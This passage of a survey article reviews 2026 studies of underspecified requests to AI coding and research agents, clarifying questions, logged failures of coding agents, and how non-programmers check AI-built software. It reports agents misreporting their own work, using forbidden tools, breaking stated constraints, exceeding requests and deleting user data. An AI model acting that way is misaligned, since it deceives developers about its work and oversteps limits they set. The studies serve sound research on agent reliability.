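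The researchers told the models to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged questions, and turned their reasoning off or down to its lowest setting. On the other hand, a question about "this chief" obviously leaves something out, and the gaps in a request for software are usually harder to see.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 practical computer tasks, such as setting who may open a folder. It combined five models (two from DeepSeek, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) with four harnesses, which are programs that run a model as an agent and decide what information and tools it gets.

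| Missing from the request | Finished the task | Respected the restrictions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The restrictions | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was missing, agents usually left the task unfinished, which the user would notice. When the restrictions were missing, agents finished as often as before but did something forbidden along the way. The zero is partly a result of the test's design, because the researchers put forbidden tools within the agents' reach without telling them the tools were forbidden. Still, a careful assistant might ask before opening a file of passwords.

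All four harnesses ran the same five models. In three of them, agents asked the user a question in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with incomplete or ambiguous requests. In the fourth, they asked in 26.6% of such runs. How often an AI asks therefore depends on the product built around the model as well as on the model.

Research agents, which search for sources and write long reports, also tend to carry on when a request leaves things out. To see what people omit, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, first collected 203 cases in which three junior researchers had reworded a query after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final wording included information missing from the first, most often the scope, such as a period or place (45%), or a precise technical term (37%).

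The researchers then introduced the same kinds of gap into complete queries from existing tests, for example by writing "pain relievers" instead of "non-aspirin NSAIDs". They tried three agents: DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. The answers covered less of what the complete queries required, especially when the scope or a technical term was missing. But in the two agents that cite sources, the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking the references would not have revealed that a report answered a different question.

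Most often, the agents showed no sign of noticing the gap in the request. When they did notice, they usually stated an assumption and went on. In three of four comparisons, answers that stated an assumption lost more quality than answers from agents that showed no sign of noticing. Agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, so this doesn't show that stating an assumption does harm. A stated assumption also gives the reader something to correct, which the scores don't measure.

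### Why repeated sampling misses the gap

If a model doesn't flag an ambiguous request, software might detect the ambiguity by giving the model the same request several times and comparing the results. Suppose ten programs written from "20% off for members" charge a member different prices for the jacket on sale. The different prices show that the request has more than one reading, and the software can ask the owner which reading is right. Several systems work this way.

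The method works only if the model interprets the same request in different ways, and often it doesn't. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) describes a task that asks for the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. The models returned the largest number every time, but the task's author had wanted the largest whole number.

Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on 378 short programming tasks whose descriptions other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They generated ten programs for each task and ran them on the same inputs. Depending on the model and the type of flaw, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong in 23% to 55% of the tasks. With the original descriptions, this happened in about one task in ten.

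Drawing more samples uncovers other readings only slowly. If each sample has a probability *q* of following a different reading, the chance that *k* samples all miss it is (1 − *q*)ᵏ. Ten samples miss a reading with a 10% probability about 35% of the time, and one with a 1% probability about 90% of the time. Reducing that 90% to 5% takes roughly 300 samples. Richter and Papadakis estimate that generating that many for each of the 378 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost over $391, compared with $1.30 for one program per task. If the model never follows the reading the user had in mind, no number of samples will reveal it.

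Agreement among the samples shows how consistently the model interprets the request, but the user may have meant something else. The ten programs come from the same model and so make the same assumptions, much as the members of Panko's groups tended to miss the same spreadsheet errors.

A program counted as "wrong" here if it failed the original task's tests, but the model's reading of the request was sometimes the more natural one. Many people would say, for example, that the maximum of 3 and 7.5 is 7.5. The program would still be wrong for someone who wanted 3, but some of these failures are due more to the request than to the model. All three models are also much less capable than the best current ones.

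### Requests written by practitioners

Researchers created most of these gaps by removing or blurring parts of a complete request. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) instead uses requests from people who work in building engineering, describing projects they had already completed. The eight projects included predicting when a building would be occupied and collecting weather data. Contributors had to describe the job as clearly and fully as they could, as if assigning it to a colleague. Seven of the eight projects came from people who described themselves as builders of AI agents.

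An AI reviewer then questioned each contributor about seven points, including the inputs, the files to deliver and the scoring, until it judged all seven clear. It used the answers to write a structured request. Six models (Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus 5.5, and GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol) worked from each version without human help, so they couldn't ask about what was missing.

| | Initial request | Structured request |
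|---|---|---|
| Graded runs | 126 | 143 |
| Unsuccessful runs | 120 | 30 |
| Caused by unclear requirements | 101 | 0 |
| Caused by tools or set-up | 15 | 11 |
| Caused by the agent | 4 | 19 |

In most of the 101 runs, the agent did reasonable engineering work but delivered it in a form that the automatic scoring couldn't accept, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. In the weather project, all nine runs by Claude models retrieved the correct data but failed because their files lacked coordinate columns, which the request hadn't asked for. A colleague who received such a file would probably have added the columns or asked for them, so a result that failed the scoring wasn't necessarily useless.

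The structured requests also told the agents how they would be scored. The reviewer asked 361 questions, and 30% of them were about the scoring rules, so some of the improvement came from knowing those rules. The zero was also nearly guaranteed, because an AI grader chose one main cause for each failure and another AI had already approved every structured request as clear.

None of the eight initial requests was complete. The objective was clear in four, and every other point was vague or missing in all eight. Completing a request took a median of 16 rounds of questions and 65 minutes of the contributor's time. The contributors knew the project from start to finish and had experience with agents, but still left out most of what the scoring required.

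### When less detail does little harm

A missing detail matters less if the request contains the same information elsewhere. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) removed one requirement at a time from two sets of programming tasks. They compared the programs written before and after by ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4. On HumanEval, whose tasks consist of a short description, the share of correct programs fell by an average of 11.8 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of competition problems, it fell by only 0.9 points.

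Competition problems typically include a description of the task, the limits on the input and several worked examples. If a line is deleted, a model can often infer the missing information from the examples.

The average change on LiveCodeBench is small because gains offset most of the losses. When a requirement was removed, an average of 39 correct programs per model became wrong and 29 wrong ones became correct. In one problem, the program had to find the shortest trip that visits every city on a road network with no loops. The answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. One model subtracted only the longest single road and got 14 instead of 11. When the researchers deleted a line that limited each road's length to a billion, the model used the right formula.

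Akli and colleagues think that such details trigger memorised solutions to similar-looking problems, and that removing them makes models work from the problem itself. They point out that for 27 problems, at least two models did better when a requirement was removed, and that the same was true of 69 problems when vaguer words replaced precise ones.

These overlaps are weaker evidence than they appear, because there were so many changes. If the improvements had been scattered at random over the 1,055 problems, about 31 and 58 problems would still have improved in two or more models. Each model also wrote only one program per version, and any rewording may change a model's answer. The memory explanation may well be right for the road problem, but the counts don't show that misleading details are common.

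The result also doesn't mean that the shop owner can safely leave things out. In 20 of the 27 problems, the deleted line was a limit on the size or range of the input, which rarely affects which answer is correct. Whether members get a discount on sale items does affect it, and a model can't work that out from the rest of the request.

Too much detail about how to do a job can also make the results worse. When Jiang and colleagues added the contributors' practical advice to the structured requests, the success rate fell from 79% to 68%. In a project on heat pumps, 15 of 18 runs that received the engineer's method followed it step by step and matched the engineer's score of 94.4. Eleven runs that looked more closely at the errors found a pattern the engineer had missed and scored at least 99.5.

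### What clarifying questions recover

Questions can recover much of what a request lacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, based 100 tasks on software jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. An AI model that knew the complete requirements played the client. The agent could ask as many questions as it liked before it began, but none afterwards. For two models, the researchers compared three conditions:

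| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Luna: tasks passed | GLM-5.3 Flash: tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Initial request | 6% | 5% |
| Initial request and answers to its questions | 49% | 39% |
| Complete requirements | 75% | 71% |

Asking questions closed between half and two-thirds of the gap. Scores without questions were so low partly because the tests, like those in *Buildrix*, required exact details such as the output format. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models that could ask questions, passed 67% of the tasks.

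Agents also misunderstood some of the answers. Across the nine models, agents later misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Even this small share matters, because a task has about five requirements and passes only if the software meets all of them.

Clarifying questions help less when the model has to detect its own uncertainty before asking them. Richter and Papadakis had GPT-4.1-mini ask a simulated user a question whenever its sampled programs disagreed. On the ambiguous tasks, this raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, compared with about 76% for the original wording. In 23% of those tasks, the programs shared the same wrong reading from the start, so the model never asked the user a question. When two wrong programs differed over a minor case, the model asked about that case and missed the larger mistake.

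Nobody answered the questions that Huang and colleagues' agents asked, so the researchers estimated the benefit of asking by substituting results from runs in which the agents had complete information. Asking raised success by an estimated 24 percentage points when the request left out the goal, but by only three when it left out restrictions on what the agent was allowed to do, which agents rarely ask about.

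*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports that performance in software tasks often levels off or declines as a model asks more questions, because some of the answers add irrelevant information. A model trained to ask useful questions matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) describes a system that writes programs for the possible answers to a question and asks the question only if those programs would behave differently. Training can also make models ask more often. The agent in *CLEAT* (2026) asked questions about 85.6% of vague instructions, so the low rates in other studies can be raised.

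An agent also has to remember what the user tells it. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) converts 75 programming tasks into conversations in which a simulated user starts with a vague request, inspects the agent's work and reveals further requirements one at a time.

| Model | Solved with complete instructions | Solved in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% |
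| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% |

An AI model classified the causes of 287 failures. Technical mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the causes, and misreadings or bad assumptions about 14%. The agent was not at fault in another 12%, where the simulated user had never mentioned the requirement. The two strongest models eventually addressed over 90% of the user's goals on average, but solved only about a quarter of the tasks. For these models, building everything correctly as the requirements accumulated was a bigger problem than finding out what the user wanted.

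### What a simulated user cannot show

A simulated user has the complete requirements from the start, while a real one may still be deciding. Li and colleagues had the original conversations between clients and freelancers, so they could see when each requirement first came up. On average, 31% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up only after the first quarter of the conversation. Some clients may not have been asked sooner, but others had probably not thought of the requirement yet. Where a client had changed their mind, the researchers gave the simulated client the final version, so it could answer questions at the start that the real client might have answered differently or not at all.

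The simulated user's manner may also affect the results. In *SWE-INTERACT*, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 29.3% of the tasks when the user simply explained the requirements on request. It solved 22.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 played a terse, critical user, and 30.7% when GPT-5.5 played that user. With 75 tasks, these differences could be due to chance, but the conversations clearly grew longer, averaging 3.6, 6.9 and 11.8 exchanges respectively.

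Raghavendra and colleagues modelled the terse user on messages from real coding sessions, especially those of experienced developers who care about exact technical details. A shop owner would not correct an agent by dictating a function name. The researchers also cite several studies warning that simulated users can be too cooperative and make agents look more successful than they are. Some tests simulate the user even more simply. In *ClarEval* (2026), the user's replies come from a prepared script, and the agents are explicitly told to ask when something is unclear.

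Real people don't always reply when a model asks for clarification, as Pickering and colleagues found with GPT-4 and non-programmers. The *Buildrix* contributors each answered questions for about an hour, but they had already finished their projects and knew the results.

Asking people to rate the questions doesn't solve the problem either. Darji and Lutellier (2025), in *Curiosity by Design*, trained a small model, Gemma-3-1B, to generate questions about unclear programming requests. Computing students found its questions more precise than the untrained model's in 68% of comparisons. But an AI model had drafted the requests, so the students were not judging questions about something they wanted themselves. One question was whether a failed request for data should "return an error message" or "throw an exception". Many shop owners would not know what that meant, though a computing student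 can see that it is a sensible question.

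## What goes wrong in recorded sessions with coding agents

In logs of people building their own software, the person who makes the request also judges the result, whereas a simulated user works from requirements somebody else wrote. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 logged sessions from 1,639 repositories, the online folders where developers keep a project's files. The developers had used tools that save conversations with coding agents, then published the logs. The sessions date from September 2024 to April 2026, so many involve agents much weaker than today's.

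### From chat logs to 16,118 episodes

The researchers counted an error only if the developer visibly corrected the agent or objected to what it had done. They had GPT-5.4 read each whole session, because a complaint in the eighth message may make sense only in light of an instruction in the third. The model listed 29,896 possible episodes, with quotations as evidence.

Many of the flagged episodes were false alarms. Sometimes the model flagged behaviour that the developer had accepted, or flagged an agent for not doing something only because the log didn't show it. The researchers therefore had GPT-5.4 check every episode against its quotations, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% genuine.

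GPT-5.4 then labelled what had gone wrong in each episode, why, and how much damage it did. To test the labels, two researchers independently classified 100 episodes and settled their differences:

| Label | The two researchers agreed | GPT-5.4 matched their final answer |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | 79% | 84% |
| Cause | 65% | 72% |
| Severity of damage | 71% | 64% |

The causes were hard to identify. When another model, Claude Opus 4.8, labelled a set of the same episodes, it agreed with GPT-5.4 on the cause only 60% of the time. The researchers at Bosch had given up on sorting requirement defects by human error for much the same reason. The shares of each cause below are therefore rough.

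### What the agents did wrong, and why

| What went wrong | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming to have finished | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked | 10.20% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.87% |

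| Cause | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Agent failed to follow a clear instruction | 36.49% |
| Impossible to determine from the log | 26.85% |
| Underspecified instruction | 15.36% |
| Agent acted before learning enough about the project | 11.11% |
| Agent went beyond the request | 9.47% |
| Agent lost track of something said earlier | 4.30% |
| Agent's usual habits overrode a stated preference | 2.44% |

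Both columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels.

In one misreading, a developer asked whether a page of memes could be paginated. The agent made the page load more memes as the user scrolled, and the developer then asked how to get to the next page. The developer had not specified whether to use separate pages or continuous scrolling. Tang and colleagues traced 44.10% of the misreadings to underspecified instructions like this one. Misreadings made up 26.95% of all episodes, so those traced to underspecified instructions made up about 12%.

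Underspecified instructions caused 15.36% of all episodes, or 21% of those with a known cause. If they also caused every unexplained episode, the total would be about 42%. The true figure is probably much lower, because the unexplained episodes are concentrated among cases of faulty code and misreported work, which underspecified instructions are less likely to cause.

These percentages don't measure how often requests are incomplete. If a developer looks at a result and asks, without complaint, for something else it needs, the researchers record no episode. The category also combines omissions with ambiguous wording, so it can't show which is more common.

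### Stated requirements that agents ignored

In the largest group of failures, the agent did not meet a requirement the developer had stated. Some agents kept asking for confirmation after the developer had told them not to. One developer wanted a minimal database change to allow empty values in a single column, but the agent expanded it into a full migration. A more complete request would not have prevented these failures, which resemble a programmer's failure to follow a sound specification.

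Broken constraints and omissions are sometimes hard to tell apart. In one episode labelled as a broken constraint, a developer wanted to let people log in without passwords. The agent's changes destroyed existing user data, and after the developer objected, the agent prepared changes that would have deleted the user database again. Tang and colleagues write that the agent should have inferred the constraint once the data loss was visible, which suggests that the developer hadn't stated it at the start. The first loss could therefore count as an omission, and only the second attempt as a broken constraint.

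Agents don't always follow standing instructions either. Many developers keep these in a file that the agent loads at the start of every session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such files with 6,541 commits (saved sets of changes) that agents had made in 268 repositories. They wrote programs to check whether the changes complied with each instruction. Average compliance was 59.8%. Agents always followed 54.4% of the instructions and never followed 37.3%. These figures may exaggerate the split, because an instruction that applies to only one commit can only count as always or never followed.

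The wording of a rule can also affect whether an agent follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with direct instructions 78.0% of the time and with conditional ones 64.2% of the time. Adding a reason to a direct instruction did not increase compliance.

Sometimes the agent hasn't read the rule. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on projects that restrict contributions from AI. None of the agents obeyed rules that required them to refuse a task or hand it over. But without extra prompting, they opened the file containing the relevant rules in only 12 of 347 runs. Some of the zero compliance rates are also based on very few runs, in one case nine.

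### Costs and corrections

In 90.50% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues studied, the developer lost only time, effort or trust. Another 8.44% did damage that was easy to reverse, such as breaking a program that had worked. Only 11 episodes did damage that was hard to reverse, including one in which an agent deleted work that the developer hadn't saved to the project's history. Severity was the least reliable label, but the experts' check and the second model both support the finding that lasting damage was rare.

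Only 1,504 episodes (9.33%) had a clear resolution in the log. In 91.49% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. Developers took over in 5.52%, and agents corrected themselves in 2.99%. The low share of self-corrections is partly due to the method, which usually misses mistakes that agents fix before anyone complains.

Errors that nobody noticed are also missing, as are those that developers fixed without mentioning them. The researchers expect these unmentioned fixes to hide more cases of faulty code than of broken constraints, since a developer can repair a small bug themselves.

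In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found signs of such hidden problems by running a security scanner on code that developers had already accepted. Code that was more than 99% agent-written introduced 0.47 possible security flaws per 1,000 new lines, compared with 0.12 for code written entirely by people. The scanner can raise false alarms, and the two groups may have been building different things. But a developer who doesn't notice a flaw won't complain about it, and someone who can't read code is even less likely to notice it.

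The measured rate of user objections depends on how they are counted. Baumann and colleagues found that users of the agent Claude Code corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and interrupted it on another 4.5%. Tang and colleagues used an earlier release of the same data as one of their two sources, but found only about 5 breakdowns per 100 user messages in command-line tools such as Claude Code. They counted only well-documented breakdowns, and one breakdown can involve several complaints. Most sessions may succeed despite frequent complaints, since an AI model gave 87.5% of the sessions in *SWE-chat* a success rating of at least 50 out of 100.

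### How the mix of errors changed

Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes per 100 user messages fell by roughly 0.8 each month. Faulty code, wrong diagnoses and unrequested work became a smaller share of episodes, while broken constraints and misreported work became a larger share.

Part of this could be because command-line sessions became more common. Broken constraints appeared in 49.49% of command-line episodes and 32.26% of episodes in code editors with a built-in assistant. Underspecified instructions caused 11.15% of command-line episodes and 17.65% of those in editors. But when Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share of broken constraints still rose significantly in both, and the share of misreadings did not change significantly in either.

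Agents seem to have improved more at writing code than at following instructions. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents more for working code than for obeying constraints or reporting honestly, because tests can check code automatically. The logs can't confirm this, since the agents, their tasks and their users all changed over the same period.

### Requirements that emerge during the work

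Developers rarely specify a whole task at the start. *Programming by Chat* (Tang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) classified 74,998 messages from 11,579 sessions in code editors. The sessions came from one of the sources used in the study of failures. Of the messages, 5.86% asked for something new, while 24.84% asked for changes to existing or unfinished code. Another 7.21% redirected an agent whose work ran but wasn't what the developer wanted.

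The low share of new requests is weak evidence on its own, because people build a feature once and may change it many times. The content of the messages is more informative. Some developers corrected a misunderstanding, one with just "Nope, still gray." Others had changed their minds, or altered another part of the system that the code now had to match. A more careful first request might have prevented some of the misunderstandings, but it couldn't have included decisions the developer hadn't made yet.

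Agents rarely asked about such decisions. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns. Most controlled tests of incomplete requests also found low rates.

Developers who publish their logs are not typical of everyone who uses agents. In *Programming by Chat*, 67.3% of the repositories had only one contributor, and many were personal or early-stage projects. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a wider group, with about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from around 235,000 people. An AI model estimated that users made 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent made the other 30% of the decisions about what to do, though some users may have been happy to leave these to it.

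Users who seemed to know the subject of the task did better. Among apparent novices, 15% of sessions ended in success backed by firm evidence such as passing tests, compared with 28% to 33% among people with at least intermediate knowledge. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and estimated value, but the model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions and whether they corrected the agent. Clear instructions may therefore explain the result as much as knowledge of the subject does.

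### How professionals direct agents

For *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025) watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 others. The title refers to vibe coding, building software by describing it to an AI and judging the result by running it, with little or no reading of the code.

Eleven of the 13 developers wrote a plan themselves or revised one that the agent had drafted. The other two were only fixing bugs. Two of the plans had about 70 steps, but the developers using them never let the agent carry out more than six at a time. Across all 13, the median was 1.8 steps per prompt.

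One developer asked an agent to let users score annotations from 1 to 4. The developer specified which keys users would press, where the score would appear, what should happen when they saved and which part of the screen to leave alone. The developer also listed the steps and told the agent to do only the first. These instructions settled many choices that the shop owner's "20% off for members" leaves open, and the developer could check the first step before the agent built on it.

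Nine of the 13, all working in areas they knew well, reviewed every change the agent made. Three working on unfamiliar tasks watched the agent's decisions and tested the results, but did not necessarily read the code.

In the survey, 28 people described agents as suitable for following a well-defined plan and two as unsuitable. All seven who mentioned vague or open-ended tasks considered agents unsuitable for such tasks. For business logic and other work that requires knowledge of the field, two people considered agents suitable and 15 unsuitable. The participants didn't dislike the technology, since Huang and colleagues recruited them through AI-related software projects. The study didn't measure whether planning and review led to fewer errors, and agents have improved since the researchers collected their data in autumn 2025.

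A later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), suggests that close supervision has limits even among developers. Among 203 developers who use coding agents, the most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction (65%), and 51% had stepped in because it changed more than they had requested. When instructions are ambiguous, 57% want the agent to stop and check with them.

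About half of respondents (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code that agents wrote. But 61% of these reviewers often let agents take at least one type of action, such as running a risky command or going online, without looking closely at the request. Among all respondents, 69% agreed that agents produce too much code to read line by line, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

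## Non-programmers building and checking software with AI

The developers in the recorded sessions could read an agent's code when they chose to. People who can't read code have to judge it from an explanation or from what the finished program does. *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025) tested how well business professionals can find mistakes from an explanation alone.

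### Looking for mistakes in an AI's analysis

Virk and Liu recruited ten people who worked in marketing, sales or business development and had no professional experience of programming or data science. Each person reviewed an AI model's answers to eight questions about 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary TV company. The model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run code to answer each question, but participants saw only a description of its methods and results. The researchers edited these descriptions where necessary to match the code.

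Every task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes and that some may be hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before listing its shortcomings. They earned $8, and the three who did best received another $6.

Even so, they did not consistently find any of the flaws. One question asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people noticed, though they only had to compare the answer with the question.

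Participants overlooked missing elements more often than explicit mistakes. In one task, the AI had to add factors that might help predict sales, and no participant named the ones it should have included. Most participants also failed to notice that an explanation of sudden sales peaks ignored seasonal effects such as holidays, which marketing professionals know well. People who check spreadsheets similarly find about half of the wrong formulas but very few omissions.

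Lack of technical knowledge doesn't fully explain these results, because over 70% of the flaws people did find involved technical content. Virk and Liu think participants had trouble applying what they knew in an unfamiliar technical setting. Some participants wanted graphs or forecasts instead of statistical measures, and one chief marketing officer complained that "we're just supposed to trust the results".

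Some of the flaws are debatable. One task was to find the settings, such as advertising spending, that would maximise sales "within reasonable ranges". The AI stayed within the ranges in the past data, which Virk and Liu count as a mistake that all ten people missed. A cautious analyst might have done the same, because the data don't show what happens at higher levels of spending. The request didn't define "reasonable", so it may be as much at fault as the AI's answer.

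In a second survey, Virk and Liu tested whether a better presentation would help. Eighteen new participants each reviewed four answers divided into clear steps and four that also listed two alternatives for each step. Eight of nine people who saw only the steps noticed that the AI had tested only one price, compared with four of nine who also saw alternatives.

But on four of the other tasks, people who saw the alternatives found the most flaws. The alternatives did not point to these flaws, so the lists may simply have made people think harder. Each group had only nine or ten people, so chance could explain much of the difference in either direction.

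The surveys had no comparison group of data analysts, so they can't show how much training would have helped. Llama 3.1 70B dates from 2024, so current models would probably make fewer of these mistakes. But the participants had an advantage over ordinary users, because the researchers had made sure the explanations were accurate.

### What vibe coders report about checking

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders. A third were non-developers, a third were novices who had done some coursework or small projects, and a third had professional or academic programming experience. The table shows each group's median agreement with six statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

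| Statement (shortened) | Non-developers | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I let the AI write most or all of the code | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| I provide detailed context, such as data or examples | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| If an error occurs, I re-prompt instead of debugging | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| I sometimes give up on debugging because I can't understand the code | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| I test or review the code carefully before using it | 4 | 4 | 4 |
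| The code is often fragile or error-prone | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The groups differed significantly on the first four statements but not on the last two. Non-developers seem to know that the code may be faulty, but they are less able to do anything about it. They also give the AI less context, which leaves it with more choices to make.

When Fawzy and colleagues asked how often people check code before using it, about 45% of professionals answered "always" and about 45% of novices answered "often". Non-developers generally reported checking less often, and only that group included people who said they never check. These answers fit poorly with the equal scores for careful testing in the table. One possible reason is that a professional may take "checking" to mean reading the code, while someone who can't read it may take it to mean clicking a few buttons.

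Re-prompting can be reasonable, since an agent can often fix an error that a person describes accurately, and professionals re-prompt too.

The researchers also tested whether practice explained the differences. People who spent more hours a week coding without AI re-prompted less and checked more often. Once the analysis controlled for those hours, and for how much and how long people had used AI for coding, their group no longer predicted these habits. Programming experience may still matter, because much of the difference between the groups is in how much time they spend coding without AI.

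All the answers are self-reported, and people may exaggerate how carefully they work. The groups are also less distinct than their names suggest. Only 46% of the non-developers said they never code without AI. Of the 96 people the researchers could match to a screening survey four weeks earlier, 25 had placed themselves in a different group then.

### Programs that only seem to work

A person who checks a program by using it may miss a fault that the screen hides. *FlowCheck* (Vir, Chilton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an online shop that displays "Discount applied!" when a customer enters a valid code, but the total stays the same. The program calculates the lower total but never saves or displays it.

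To study such failures, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and Lovable, a commercial service that makes apps from descriptions, build four applications each. Each application went through four scripted stages, in which the system built it, added a feature, reorganised the code and changed a feature. The researchers wrote down what they expected before the systems began, and checked the results by hand.

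They found 23 distinct failures, including these:

| What should have happened | What happened | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Each speaker at a workshop can fill only one slot | The limit disappeared after a later request to allow several speakers per slot | All three |
| A task can't go straight from "not started" to "finished" | It could after the task board became a whiteboard | All three |
| Favourite images stay the same after the page reloads | Different images became favourites | All three |
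| A card dropped on the archive area goes into the archive | Nothing happened | Claude, DeepSeek |
| The list of speakers survives a reload | The list was gone | Lovable |

Most of these are the agents' mistakes, because no user wrote the requests. For example, letting several speakers share a slot doesn't conflict with limiting each speaker to one slot. The lost list is closer to an omission. The phrase "my speaker list" in the prompt implies that the list should still be there the next day, and a person could easily leave that requirement unsaid. Somebody who tried the app once without reloading the page wouldn't see the problem.

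The paper doesn't report how many expectations the researchers checked, so the 23 failures can't be turned into an error rate. It also doesn't measure how often non-programmers would have described these applications badly, because the prompts were scripted.

Vir and colleagues designed FlowCheck to let people state what they expect without reading code. The user opens the application and fills in a sentence of the form "When I take this action, these update" by clicking on the screen. For the discount, they would click the "Apply" button and then the total. FlowCheck turns the clicks into a constraint such as this one:

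P(w(total, r(promoInput)) | A(applyPromoBtn)) = 1

Here A is the user's action, w means the program writes a new value, and r means it reads one. The constraint requires that whenever someone clicks the button, the program updates the total using the code they typed. The 1 at the end means this must always happen, and a 0 would mean it must never happen. FlowCheck searches the program, without running it, for any path that starts with the click and ends without updating the total, and it finds one in the faulty shop.

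A constraint like this checks where a value comes from but not whether the arithmetic is right. If the shop owner wanted 25% off and the program took off 20%, the check would still pass because the total would depend on the discount code.

To test FlowCheck, the researchers wrote 14 to 21 constraints for each of four new applications and introduced 30 faults that broke some of those constraints. FlowCheck caught all 30 with no false alarms. The researchers also asked three AI models to find bugs in the same code, and Claude Opus 4.7 with a detailed prompt did best, finding 26.

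The comparison favours FlowCheck because it had the constraints that the faults broke, while the models had at most a list of features and a general checklist. It shows that software can reliably check an expectation once somebody has stated it. No users took part, though Vir and colleagues plan a study with vibe coders. Pointing at the screen may prevent some wording errors, but it won't remind a shop owner to state a rule for refunds. People who filled in AutoTap's smart-home templates also sometimes asked for the opposite of what they meant.

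### A working application for school trips

Non-programmers can also get useful software this way. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (Mancas and Mancas, 2026) describes how one of its authors, a primary-school teacher with no background in software development, had an AI build an application for managing school trips. She wrote most of the specification, in Romanian. Under its rules, for example, a class has between 10 and 27 pupils, and only pupils in a class can join that class's trips.

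Google AI Studio built the application in about seven minutes. Its menus were in fluent Romanian, and when the teacher added someone to a trip, it offered only pupils from the right class. It also included useful features she hadn't asked for, such as a column showing who had paid.

She and her co-author, a computer scientist, then spent more than 24 hours testing it. She tested how the application behaved, while he examined the database and its queries. They found several departures from the specification:

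- The teacher had asked for a Microsoft Access program but got a web application that imitated one.
- The calendar rejected birth dates that were too early, but anyone could type in a forbidden date by hand, even one in the future.
- In one table of totals, the headings were one column out of line with the numbers.

Mancas and Mancas conclude that the application enforces all the rules they requested, which is too generous given the problem with birth dates.

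The application also failed to enforce rules that the specification didn't contain. The authors had deliberately left out a rule against duplicate trips, to see whether the AI would add it. It didn't, so a class could visit the same place twice on the same day. They also hadn't stated when a trip could take place, because they thought this was obvious. The application let them move a 2025 class's trip to 2030 or to the year 1.

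The AI could reasonably have prevented a school trip in the year 1, since any reader would reject it. The exact rule is harder to guess. Mancas and Mancas wanted to allow trips in the class's year or the next one, because the school year begins in autumn and ends the following summer.

The teacher was better prepared than most people, since she was a skilled user of Access and had completed a course on Google's AI tools. Her co-author added four technical requirements, including that every link between tables must point to an existing record. He also built a comparable Access program from the same specification in about four hours, so an expert wouldn't necessarily have saved time by using the AI. The teacher's alternative to using the AI was to ask him to build the program, as she had done in the past.

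This is a single case in which people judged their own project. Much of the writing about vibe coding is of this kind. *Vibe Coding in Software Development* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) identified 146 sources directly about the practice, of which 45 were experience reports and only 54 were empirical studies.

The specification for the school-trips application also left out a rule for who may see the pupils' names and birth dates. It described a single-user program, but the authors published the result online so that several people could test it. This did no harm because the pupils were invented, but a school with real data would need such a rule.

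### Data that anyone could open

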